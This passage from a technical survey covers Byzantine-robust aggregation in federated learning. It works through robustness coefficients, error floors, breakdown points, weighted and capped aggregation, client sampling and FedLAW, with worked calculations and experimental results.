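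Karimireddy and colleagues propose a different preliminary step called bucketing. The server averages randomly chosen groups of vectors before it applies a robust rule. With groups of two, the averages vary about half as much as single vectors, but an attacker can corrupt the honest vector that shares its group. Against the mimic attack, bucketing raised the accuracy of the geometric median to 91.17%, the coordinate-wise median to 78.60% and Krum to 53.15%.

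### A coefficient for robustness

Allouah and colleagues describe the quality of a rule with a single number, $\kappa$. Let $R$ be the rule's output for the vectors $g_1,\dots,g_n$. The rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible vectors and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\|R-\bar g_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average over $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest vectors.

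The condition covers every set $S$ because the server cannot identify the honest clients. In the example with five gradients, the median is 5, the benign average is 4 and the benign variance is 11.5, so the ratio of squared error to variance is $1/11.5$, or about 0.09. If the client that sent 0 were the attacker instead, the other four gradients would have an average of 10 and a variance of 71.5, and the ratio would be $25/71.5$, or about 0.35 (own arithmetic).

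No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, suppose four of 20 clients are malicious, and 16 of the clients' vectors are 0 and four are 1. If the 16 zeros are the honest vectors, they have no variance, so the rule must output 0. If the four ones and 12 of the zeros are honest, the honest average is $1/4$ and the variance is $3/16$. The output is still 0, so its squared error is $1/16$, a third of the variance, and $\kappa$ must be at least $1/3$ (own arithmetic).

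The coefficients proved for actual rules are larger. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists formulas for several rules. It also cites a lemma from *Fixing by Mixing* showing that mixing changes a coefficient $\kappa$ to at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. The table shows my calculations from these formulas for two cases.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$, 4 of 20 malicious | Proven $\kappa$, 1 of 100 malicious |
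|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Krum | 8 | 6.06 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 18 | 0.57 |

Mixing cuts Krum's proven coefficient by a factor of ten when one of 100 clients is an attacker, but more than doubles it when four of 20 are. These coefficients are upper limits, and a rule can do much better in a particular case, as mixing did against the mimic attack.

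### The error floor

The coefficient multiplies the variance of the benign gradients, which depends on how much the clients differ. Under the $(G,B)$-dissimilarity condition from the first section, this variance is at most $G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$. $G$ limits the variance where the average benign gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast the variance can grow as the norm of that gradient increases.

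Suppose the server runs gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, and write its output in round $t$ as $\nabla F_H(w_t)+e_t$. The error then satisfies

$$\|e_t\|^2\le\kappa\bigl(G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_H(w_t)\|^2\bigr).$$

If $F_H$ is $L$-smooth and the learning rate is $1/L$, one step changes the benign loss as follows:

$$F_H(w_{t+1})\le F_H(w_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla F_H(w_t)\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|e_t\|^2.$$

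The loss is certain to fall as long as the squared gradient norm exceeds the squared error, which holds whenever $(1-\kappa B^2)\|\nabla F_H(w_t)\|^2>\kappa G^2$. Once the gradient is too small to satisfy this inequality, the attackers may be able to cancel all further progress.

Allouah and colleagues add up these steps over $T$ rounds. If $\kappa B^2<1$, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F_H(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\,(F_H(w_0)-F_H^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

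where $F_H^*$ is the lowest benign loss. The second term fades with more training, but the first does not. It is the error floor. For losses that satisfy the PL inequality, the corresponding floor on the excess loss is $\kappa G^2/(2\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$.

When four of 20 clients are malicious and the coefficient has its best conceivable value, $1/3$, the floor on the squared gradient simplifies to $G^2/(3-B^2)$ (own arithmetic).

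| $B^2$ | Floor on the squared benign gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | $G^2/3$ |
| 1 | $G^2/2$ |
| 2 | $G^2$ |
| 3 | No guarantee |

The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ also slows the guaranteed progress. At $B^2=2$ it is $1/3$, so the bound allows training to take three times as long. Allouah and colleagues saw such slowdowns in experiments but leave open whether every robust method must cause them.

In the mimic example, $G=4$ and $B=0$, so the floor is $16/3$, which puts the final parameter within 1.15 of the benign-only solution. The trimmed mean ended 0.67 away, but its proven coefficient of 2.67 guarantees only a distance of 3.27, which would not rule out either group's private optimum. With that coefficient, the guarantee would disappear at $B^2=0.375$ instead of 3 (own arithmetic).

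### The breakdown point

For the best conceivable rule, $\kappa B^2<1$ is the same as

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without this condition. For smooth, strongly convex average losses and $G>0$, an algorithm can guarantee an excess benign loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if the condition holds and

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

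The breakdown point is therefore $1/(2+B^2)$, which equals one half only if $B=0$. For non-convex losses, the squared gradient has a lower bound that is exactly a quarter of the floor for the best possible $\kappa$.

Like the impossibility proof for redundancy, this proof compares two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. One group of $f$ clients has steep losses with their minimum at some point $z$, and another group of $f$ has equally steep losses with their minimum at 0. A different steep group is malicious in each scenario. The other $n-2f$ clients are honest in both and have shallow losses with their minimum at 0. These shallow losses have little effect on the benign minimum, so its location depends strongly on which steep group is honest. At or above the breakdown point, the $(G,B)$ condition allows the shallow losses to become arbitrarily shallow while $z$ moves arbitrarily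 far from 0, so no finite error bound can hold in both scenarios.

Differences in curvature can make $B$ large. If every benign loss is convex, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant among the benign clients. With $L_{\max}=2\mu$, $B^2$ is 3 and the breakdown point is 20%. With $L_{\max}=10\mu$, the breakdown point is below 5% (own arithmetic). The formula can overestimate $B$, so a system may tolerate more attackers than these percentages indicate.

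In practice, robust training can fail even when well under half of the clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed their gradients. They combined mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. All four methods failed to converge when there were four or more attackers, which made more than a quarter of the clients malicious.

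A limit of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$. The test is consistent with the theory but does not show that the four methods reached the theoretical limit. They may have failed earlier because their coefficients were too large. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves the best conceivable $\kappa$. With mixing, several rules achieve an error of the best possible order, but their guarantees hold only up to a smaller share of attackers.

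### When the floor disappears

If $G=0$, the floor is zero. The dissimilarity condition then makes every benign gradient zero wherever their average is zero, so clients with convex losses share a minimiser. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the training data, typically satisfy the condition with $G=0$. As training proceeds, the honest gradients become more alike, which leaves attackers less variation to hide in. The aggregator must adapt to this shrinking variation without taking its size as an input.

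They prove that the benign gradient then goes to zero even with noisy gradients, but only if $B^2<1/(60c\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregator. With $c=1$ and 20% malicious clients, $B^2$ would have to be below 0.083 (own arithmetic).

The limit on $B$ matters because a shared minimiser alone is not enough, as the example with unique data showed in the previous section. Suppose that only $k$ of the $h$ benign clients have data about some feature, so that along one direction these $k$ clients send the same gradient and the others send zero. The variance along this direction is $h/k-1$ times the squared average gradient, so $B^2$ must be at least $h/k-1$. Substituting that value into the breakdown condition reduces it to

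$$k>f.$$

With 80 benign and 20 malicious clients, at least 21 benign clients must therefore hold the data, which is the same number required for redundancy. The 15 phones with dialect text would give $B^2\approx4.33$ and a breakdown point of about 16% (my calculation).

If the benign loss is strongly convex, a zero gradient means that training has recovered the benign-only solution exactly. An over-parameterised network usually has many solutions with zero benign loss, and the theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

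### Noise in the gradients

Clients usually estimate their gradients from random samples of their data, which adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without attackers, this noise averages out over many rounds. Attackers can send vectors that stay within the range of the noise but are always shifted in the same direction, so the errors accumulate even though no single round looks suspicious. One such attack, "a little is enough", estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and sends a vector a small number of standard deviations from the mean.

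This can prevent exact recovery even if all clients draw from the same data. With $G=B=0$ and $\kappa=1/3$, attackers could bias the server's gradient by up to $\sigma/\sqrt3$ in every round, by my calculation. The same effect causes the $\sigma^2$ term in the previous section's theorem on local steps.

Momentum reduces the noise before the server aggregates the vectors. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients,

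$$m_i^t=\beta\, m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t,$$

and sends $m_i^t$ instead of $g_i^t$. With $\beta=0.9$, the running average has about $1/19$ of the variance of a single gradient if the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly (own arithmetic). Attackers then have to stay within a much narrower range.

A fixed $\beta$ shrinks the noise term but does not remove it. Peng and colleagues let the running average cover more rounds as the planned training time grows, and they use a smaller learning rate. The noise term in their bound then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Variance reduction instead makes each gradient estimate more precise by correcting it with gradients from earlier in training.

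Neither technique makes clients' data more alike. An honest client with unusual data still sends an unusual vector after averaging over a thousand rounds, so the error floor from $G$ remains.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need a value for $f$, which is not available to the server. Chen and colleagues study what happens if the server uses an estimate $\hat f$ instead.

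If $\hat f$ is too low, training can fail completely. When two attackers both send huge values, a trimmed mean with $\hat f=1$ discards only one of them and averages the other with the honest values. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any $\hat f<f$, one can choose a rule designed for $\hat f$ attackers, a set of losses and an attack that make the benign loss grow without limit from any starting point and at any fixed learning rate.

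If $\hat f$ is too high, the error stays finite but grows. For every rule designed for $\hat f\ge f$ attackers, there are benign losses for which training either never leaves its starting point or has a long-run average squared gradient that reaches at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}\,G^2.$$

The formula does not give zero when $f=0$. With 20 clients and no attackers, it gives $G^2/4$ for $\hat f=4$ and $0.82\,G^2$ for $\hat f=9$ (own arithmetic).

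The proof uses a group of $\hat f$ honest clients whose losses have their minimum at $-1$, while every other client's loss has its minimum at 0. With 20 honest clients and $\hat f=4$, the average loss has its minimum at $-0.2$. The 16 clients whose minimum is at 0 always send identical gradients, and a rule that tolerates four attackers must output exactly that gradient, because the remaining four clients might be malicious. If training converges, it therefore ends at 0, and the losses of four honest clients have no effect on the result.

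Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent random vectors. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two levels of heterogeneity.

| $\hat f$ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
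| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined the model, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when clients' data were similar and by about 11 when they were very different. With $\hat f=4$ and very different data, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. The attackers' random vectors probably took up many of the extreme positions that the rule discards, so it discarded fewer honest values, but a cleverer attacker would avoid those positions.

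### When plain averaging does better

A robust rule always risks discarding information from honest clients, and when clients differ greatly, this can cause more error than the attack. In the mimic example, plain averaging ended closer to the benign-only solution than any robust rule did. The same happened in the label-flipping test by Peng and colleagues described earlier, when each client held images of a single digit.

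Their analysis compares two distances from the average benign gradient: $A$, the limit for malicious gradients from the second section, and $\xi$, the corresponding limit for benign ones. With the malicious share $\alpha$, the floor on the squared benign gradient is of order $\alpha^2A^2$ for plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule. The coefficient $\rho$ is similar to $\kappa$ but relates the error to the most distant honest vector instead of the variance. The two bounds have the same constant factors, so plain averaging has the better guarantee if

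$$\alpha A<\rho\,\xi.$$

Peng and colleagues also prove that, for every rule, $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ and 1. With 20% malicious clients, $\rho$ is at least $1/3$, so plain averaging has a better guarantee than any robust rule when $A<1.67\,\xi$. In the mimic example, $A$ and $\xi$ are both 4, so the attackers shift the plain average by 0.8, while no robust rule can guarantee an error below 1.33. The final parameters of 3.4 and 3.67 result from errors of exactly these sizes (own arithmetic).

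$A$ and $\xi$ tend to be similar when each honest client holds only one class of data. An honest client with only images of 3s sends a gradient far from the average, and so does an attacker who mislabels its images. Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression that $A$ is then at most of the same order as $\xi$, if the clients' inputs have similar magnitudes. Plain averaging then achieves the best order of error possible for an algorithm that does not know which clients are malicious.

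The experiments varied how much the clients differed and how strong the attack was. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a small neural network on handwritten digits. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, groups similar gradients and discards the groups it flags as suspicious. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Clients' data | Attacker's labels | Plain average | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
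|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | All flipped | 94.15 | 93.71 | 94.37 |
| Different | All flipped | 83.27 | 80.54 | 94.49 |
| Extremely different | None flipped | 94.56 | 80.08 | 86.81 |
| Extremely different | All flipped | 85.05 | 72.58 | 81.62 |

Plain averaging did best when the clients were extremely different. The trimmed mean was already 14 percentage points behind it there when the attacker flipped no labels, so the attack did not cause most of the gap. With moderately different clients and a strong attack, LFighter was 11 points ahead of plain averaging. The change between the two regimes was abrupt. At a level of heterogeneity just below the extreme one, LFighter still reached 93.96% against the strongest attack, compared with 83.12% for plain averaging.

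In networks without a server, the connections between clients also matter. In their 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues study clients that each combine their own model with those of their neighbours. They identify three situations in which plain weighted averaging can beat robust rules if the data are different enough:

- The malicious share in some honest client's neighbourhood exceeds the share in the whole network.
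- The honest clients do not form a connected network once the malicious ones are removed.
- The honest clients have few connections to each other, and some of them have a high share of malicious neighbours.

If one of ten clients is an attacker, it makes up 10% of the network. But for an honest client with only two neighbours, one of them the attacker, a third of the models it combines are the attacker's, and a robust rule has to cope with that local third. The error of weighted averaging depends on the overall 10%, because averaging passes information through the whole network, including through malicious clients. In an experiment with ten clients, weighted averaging was about equally accurate in two differently shaped networks, while five robust rules were much less accurate than it in one of them.

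Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure e-mail system in which some users mark spam as legitimate to corrupt a shared filter. Averaging may be the better choice if those users can change only the labels, but not if they can also modify the software that computes the updates.

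## Counting attackers by weight instead of by number

The robust rules in the previous section count every client once, so their guarantees depend on the number of malicious clients. A weighted average depends on those clients' share of the total weight, which can be very different from their share of the clients. FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more examples, while trust scores and FheFL's non-poisoning rates change the weights in every round. Some servers update the model whenever any client finishes, which gives fast clients more influence than slow ones. If a server selects a few clients at random for each round, the malicious share varies between rounds even when all weights are equal.

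### Robust rules for unequal weights

*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) studies servers that do not wait for slow clients. In one of its experiments, 17 clients sent updates at rates proportional to the squares of the numbers 1 to 17, so the fastest client sent 289 times as many as the slowest. Eight malicious clients would send 11% of all updates if they were the slowest eight and 84% if they were the fastest (own arithmetic). Dahan and Levy therefore limit the malicious share of updates rather than of clients.

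Their definition of a robust rule works for any weights. Client $i$ sends the vector $g_i$ with weight $s_i$, for example the number of updates it has sent so far. Let $\lambda<1/2$ be an upper limit on the malicious weight share $\alpha$, and let $\bar g_H$ be the weighted average of the benign vectors. Each benign client's vector has an expected squared distance of at most $\rho_i^2$ from $\bar g_H$, and $\rho^2$ is the weighted average of these limits. A rule with output $R$ is $(c_\lambda,\lambda)$-weighted robust if, for all such vectors and weights,

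$$\mathbb E\,\|R-\bar g_H\|^2\le c_\lambda\,\rho^2.$$

The published definition omits the square on the left, but the convergence analysis uses the squared error. The constant $c_\lambda$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the previous section. With equal weights, $\lambda$ is a limit on the fraction of malicious clients.

Two familiar rules have weighted versions that meet this definition. For the weighted median, the server sorts the values of each parameter's gradient and adds up the weights from the smallest value until the sum passes half the total. The weighted geometric median is the point $y$ that minimises $\sum_i s_i\|y-g_i\|$. Dahan and Levy give the same constant for both:

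$$c_\lambda=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

| Limit on the malicious weight share, $\lambda$ | $c_\lambda$ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 1.78 |
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 30.25 |
| 0.49 | 650.25 |

A malicious weight share below one half therefore guarantees a bounded error but not the benign average, and the bound grows very quickly near one half. Suppose benign clients with 49% of the weight send the gradient 0, benign clients with 11% send 1, and malicious clients with the remaining 40% also send 1. The weighted median is 1, while the benign average is about 0.18. The squared error is about 4.5 times the benign variance, well within the limit of 9, but the server's gradient is more than five times the benign average (own arithmetic). The definition requires the output to equal the benign average only if $\rho=0$, meaning all benign clients send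 the same vector.

The weighted median's constant is 1 even at $\lambda=0$, because a median can differ from the average without any attack. Dahan and Levy add a second step to correct this. The server takes the vectors closest to the robust output until they make up a share $1-\lambda$ of the weight, then averages them. The constant they prove for this step, $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$, goes to zero with $\lambda$, but it is smaller than the plain weighted median's only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.8% (own arithmetic).

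### Why their training still converges

For convex losses on a bounded region, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected excess loss after $T$ updates is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1+c_\lambda n}}{\sqrt T},$$

leaving out factors for the size of the region, the smoothness of the loss and the delays in the first term. Here $\tilde\sigma$ measures gradient noise, including the effect of uneven delays. The bound goes to zero for any fixed $\lambda<1/2$, so there is no error floor.

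The proof assumes that all clients draw their examples independently from the same distribution. Each benign client combines the gradients from its whole history, and after $s_i$ updates the expected squared error of its estimate is at most $\tilde\sigma^2/s_i$. The benign vectors therefore become more alike, and $\rho$ shrinks. Weighting by the number of updates suits this method because the clients with the most weight have the most precise estimates. If the clients' distributions differed, their vectors would approach different gradients and $\rho$ would stay above zero.

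Attackers can still make training much slower. With 17 clients and $\lambda=0.4$, the factor $1+c_\lambda n$ is 154, so reducing the noise term to a given level could take 154 times as many updates as with $c_\lambda=0$ (own arithmetic). The theorem guarantees a low loss but not particular parameters.

In the experiment with 17 clients, eight were malicious and sent 30% or 40% of the updates. Models trained with the weighted rules classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than those trained with the unweighted rules. The constants are consistent with this result. Counting clients gives a malicious share of 8/17 and $c_\lambda=81$, while a weight share of 0.4 gives $c_\lambda=9$ (own arithmetic).

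### Clients that inflate their weight

A server can count updates itself, but it relies on clients to report how many examples they hold. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and two malicious ones claim ten times as much as they have. Their weight share is then $20/28$, or about 71% (own arithmetic). A weighted median therefore returns whatever vector the two attackers agree to send, even though the other eight clients are honest.

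*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls this a weight attack. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview from a signal processing perspective, treats it as a challenge unique to this setting, because attackers can corrupt both their own contributions and how the server combines everyone's.

The server could use an unweighted rule, which ignores sample counts, but it would lose accuracy even without attackers. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) reports experiments on three datasets in which clients held very unequal amounts of data. Rules that ignored the counts were consistently less accurate than rules that used them. Clients with more data tend to send more precise updates, and an unweighted rule gives those updates no extra weight.

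Sample counts also help a server judge unusual updates. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) points out that an outlying gradient from a client with few examples is weak evidence of an attack, because small samples are noisy. Its proposed method lets the server account for this, but the guarantee requires the malicious shares of both clients and samples to be small.

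Portnoy and colleagues keep the counts but cap them. Let $s_i$ now be the number of examples that client $i$ reports, and suppose that at most $f$ clients are malicious. The server replaces each count by $\min(s_i,U)$. It chooses the largest cap $U$ for which the $f$ clients with the highest counts hold at most a share $\lambda$ of the weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }f}\min(s_i,U)}{\sum_{i=1}^n\min(s_i,U)}\le\lambda.$$

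Suppose the eight honest clients have 1,000 examples each and the two attackers claim 10,000 each. For $\lambda=0.4$ the cap is 2,666, and for $\lambda=0.2$ it is 1,000 (own arithmetic). The server need not know who lied, because the limit holds for every group of $f$ clients. Portnoy and colleagues also show that no other adjustment can meet the limit with a smaller total change to the reported counts. If there are too many clients to examine, a large enough random sample of counts suffices to set the cap with high probability.

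They tested the cap on two tasks, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and recognising handwritten digits. In one attack, a single client claimed 10 million examples and sent back the server's model with the sign of every parameter reversed. When the server used the reported counts, accuracy fell below random guessing, even with a median or trimmed mean. In the digit task, the clients had only 60,000 images in total, so by my calculation this client held more than 99% of the weight. With capped counts, the median and trimmed mean remained accurate even when 10% of the clients were malicious and each claimed a million examples.

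The experiments set $\lambda$ to 50%. Portnoy and colleagues themselves state that a weighted median needs a value below one half, and Dahan and Levy's constant is infinite at exactly one half. The cap therefore worked against these attacks at a setting the theory does not cover, and a stronger attack might require a lower cap.

### What the cap costs honest clients

A lower cap reduces the weight of any honest client with a lot of data. Suppose nine clients each have 1,000 examples and the loss $(w-1)^2$, while a tenth honest client has 10,000 examples and the loss $(w-5)^2$. Weighted by sample count, the tenth client has about 53% of the weight and training ends at $w=3.11$. If the server allows for one attacker and sets $\lambda=0.2$, the cap is 2,250 examples. The tenth client's weight falls to 20%, and plain weighted averaging ends at $w=1.8$ (own arithmetic).

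No client attacked in this example, but training no longer minimizes the average loss over all data points. Portnoy and colleagues acknowledge that the cap inevitably changes the training objective in this way. In their experiments without attackers, models trained with capped weights were about as accurate as those trained with full weights. Ignoring counts gave clearly worse results, especially with the median. This suggests the change was small for those datasets. It would matter more if the largest clients held data that no other client had.

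### Rounds in which attackers have a majority

Sampling can undo a benign majority without any false claims. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten at random, it will sometimes select five or more of them. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, use the standard formula for drawing without replacement. If the server selects $m$ of $n$ clients, the probability that exactly $k$ of them are malicious is

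$$\frac{\binom{f}{k}\binom{n-f}{m-k}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

Summing this over $k\ge5$ gives about 2.5%, or about five rounds in 200. The table compares sample sizes when 20 of 100 clients are malicious (own arithmetic).

| Clients selected per round | Chance that at least half are malicious | Chance of at least one such round in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 0.065% | 12% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |

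Such a round violates the conditions of a robust rule, but Maric and Abbas stress that training does not necessarily fail. The damage depends on what the attackers can send. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a malicious majority in one round can destroy the whole training run. This is clearly possible if attackers can send vectors of any length.

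If the server shortens long vectors, the damage is limited but can persist. Suppose that every benign client has the loss $\frac12w^2$, and that each round the server takes the median of the vectors from ten of the 100 clients, after limiting each vector to length 10. The 20 attackers always send $-10$. In most rounds they have no effect on the median, but occasionally enough of them are sampled to push the parameter away from 0. The parameter never converges, and its long-run average is about 0.15 (own arithmetic). If all 100 clients took part in every round, it would converge to 0.

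The risk is higher if malicious clients are available more often than benign ones. If 20 malicious clients take part in every round and 80 benign clients each take part in a quarter of the rounds, the attackers make up about half of a typical round despite being a fifth of the population (own calculation). Maric and Abbas add that attackers may wait for rounds in which few benign clients are available.

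### How many clients to select

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients a server must select to avoid malicious majorities throughout training. Write $q=f/n$ for the malicious fraction, $T$ for the number of rounds and $\delta$ for the acceptable probability of failure. It is enough to select

$$\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(4T/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}}\right\rceil+2$$

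clients per round, or all of them if this exceeds $n$. For $q=0.2$, 200 rounds and $\delta=1\%$, the formula gives 53. This is cautious when there are only 100 clients, since 30 are already enough according to the table. But the formula does not contain $n$ except through $q$, so 53 would also be enough for a million clients (own arithmetic).

The robust rule must also allow for the worst selection likely to occur. In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues had 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, and selected 26 per round. The average selection contained 2.6 malicious clients, but the rule had to allow for 11. The best conceivable coefficient $\kappa$ from the previous section is $15/120=0.125$ for all 150 clients and $11/4=2.75$ for the selection, which is 22 times as large (own arithmetic). Selecting more clients lowers the coefficient at first, but beyond a second threshold the order of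 the error no longer improves. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 500 rounds, this threshold is about a fifth of the clients.

Their convergence theorem covers smooth losses and a heterogeneity of at most $G$, with $B=0$. If each client takes $K$ local steps, the bound on the average squared benign gradient contains the term

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. More rounds do not reduce this term. More local steps reduce the part from noise, provided that each step is small enough, but not the part from heterogeneity. A safe sample size therefore restores a bounded error but not exact recovery.

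In a test on handwritten characters with 30 malicious clients among 150, training for 500 rounds failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives 57 for this case (my calculation), so it is again conservative.

### Surviving a bad round

Other methods let the server select fewer clients by limiting the damage a malicious majority can do. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky et al., 2023) takes the change in each client's gradient since the previous model and shortens it if it is too long. If the loss is $L$-smooth, an honest client's exact gradient cannot change by more than $L$ times the distance the model has moved, so this product is a natural limit. The limit shrinks as the model settles, so a malicious majority can do less and less damage in a single round.

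The method needs large batches or occasional full gradients, which Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada consider inefficient for deep learning (*Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, 2025). In their method, DeMoA, the server stores the latest momentum vector from every client. In each round it updates the vectors of the selected clients, slightly shrinks the others and applies a robust rule to all $n$ vectors. If 20% of all clients are malicious, 20% of the vectors are malicious in every round, whichever clients the server selects.

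The stored vectors may be out of date. If the server selects 10% of the clients per round, a client waits ten rounds on average between selections, so the learning rate must be small enough that the model does not move far in the meantime. Memory can also be a problem. A vector of ten million numbers at four bytes each takes 40 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million phones would take 40 terabytes (own arithmetic).

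Otsuka and colleagues prove convergence when clients hold different data, but their bound requires the same form of limit on $B$ that Karimireddy and colleagues need when every client participates. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients and 10% of clients selected per round, DeMoA was the most accurate method, and several existing methods failed. DeMoA removes the extra risk from sampling clients, but the differences among benign clients remain.

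### Learning the weights with the model

Parsa and colleagues let the server choose the weights as part of training. Their method, FedLAW, is meant for a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals, that take part in every round. It looks for the parameters $w$ and weights $p_i$ that solve

$$\min_{w,\,p}\;\sum_{i=1}^n p_iF_i(w),$$

subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i=1,\qquad 0\le p_i\le t,\qquad \text{at most } s \text{ weights are non-zero}.$$

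Without the cap $t$, the server could minimise this sum by giving all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. The limit $s$ forces it to exclude at least $n-s$ clients. If $s=n-f$ and $t=1/(n-f)$, it must exclude exactly $f$ clients and weight the rest equally.

Each update takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. The server sends out the model, collects the gradients $g_i$ and computes a trial model with the current weights.
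2. It sends out the trial model, and the clients return their losses $\tilde F_i$ and gradients there. Let $\tilde g$ be the weighted average of these new gradients.
3. The server computes a score for each client,
$$p_i+\beta\bigl(\eta\,g_i\cdot\tilde g-\tilde F_i\bigr),$$
where $\beta$ is the step size for the weights.
4. It keeps the $s$ highest scores, finds the closest weights that satisfy the constraints and uses them to update the original model.

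A client gains weight relative to the others if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average and its reported loss is low. This usually works against clients whose gradients point in a different direction, but it also favours honest clients with typical data.

Even a perfect solution to the minimisation problem can differ from the benign-only solution. Suppose six benign clients have the loss $(w-1)^2$, two have $(w-5)^2$, and two attackers copy the first group. With equal weights, the benign-only solution is 2. If the server must choose eight of the ten clients, it gets the lowest possible loss, zero, by choosing the first six and both attackers, so training ends at 1. Benign clients hold 75% of the weight, but the two with unusual data have none (own arithmetic). Gupta and Vaidya's simpler algorithm can ignore benign clients in the same way.

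The convergence theorem requires $n\ge2f+2$ and assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can approximately enforce by shortening long vectors. Under further conditions on the losses and step sizes, the weights settle and the model converges, but only to a neighbourhood of an optimum of the weighted loss. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the noise and on the bias in the server's average gradient.

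With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the proven bound on this bias is at least 32 times the heterogeneity of the benign gradients, even if all other sources of error are zero. The best possible unweighted rule would have a limit of 1.41 times the heterogeneity in this case (own arithmetic).

FedLAW did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Parsa and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, under five kinds of attack. The table shows accuracy in two CIFAR-10 tests with 40% malicious clients.

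| Attack | Differences between clients | FedLAW | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Moderate | 70.5% | 62.2% |
| Reversed gradients | High | 59.38% | 56.24% |

FedLAW was only about as good as the strongest alternatives against an attack that keeps malicious gradients within the normal variation of honest ones. The weights typically settled within 20 rounds, and malicious clients received almost none of the total weight.

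If the malicious weight does go to zero, FedLAW meets one of the two conditions for exact recovery by fading weights. The other is that the benign clients' relative weights approach those of the benign-only run. FedLAW deliberately gives benign clients unequal weights to compensate for imbalances in their data, so its final model can differ from the equally weighted benign-only solution even after the attackers have lost all influence.

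## What can be guaranteed when attackers are half or more

The robust rules so far all need a benign majority, either of clients or of weight. If anyone can register as a client, an attacker can easily overturn that majority with a Sybil attack, in which one person registers many fake clients. FheFL's 20% limit assumes that attackers must hijack real phones, which a Sybil attacker doesn't need to do.

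### Five clients at 0 and five at 1

Suppose ten clients have equal weights. Five report the loss $\frac12w^2$ and the other five report $\frac12(w-1)^2$. If the first five are benign, the benign-only solution is 0. If the other five are benign, it is 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must return the same model. Returning 0 or 1 gives an error of 1 in one case, and returning 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 in both. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the average error is still at least 0.5 in one of the cases (own arithmetic). A rule that treats all clients alike gives no reason to choose either group, and a rule that always favours the first five fails when they are the attackers.

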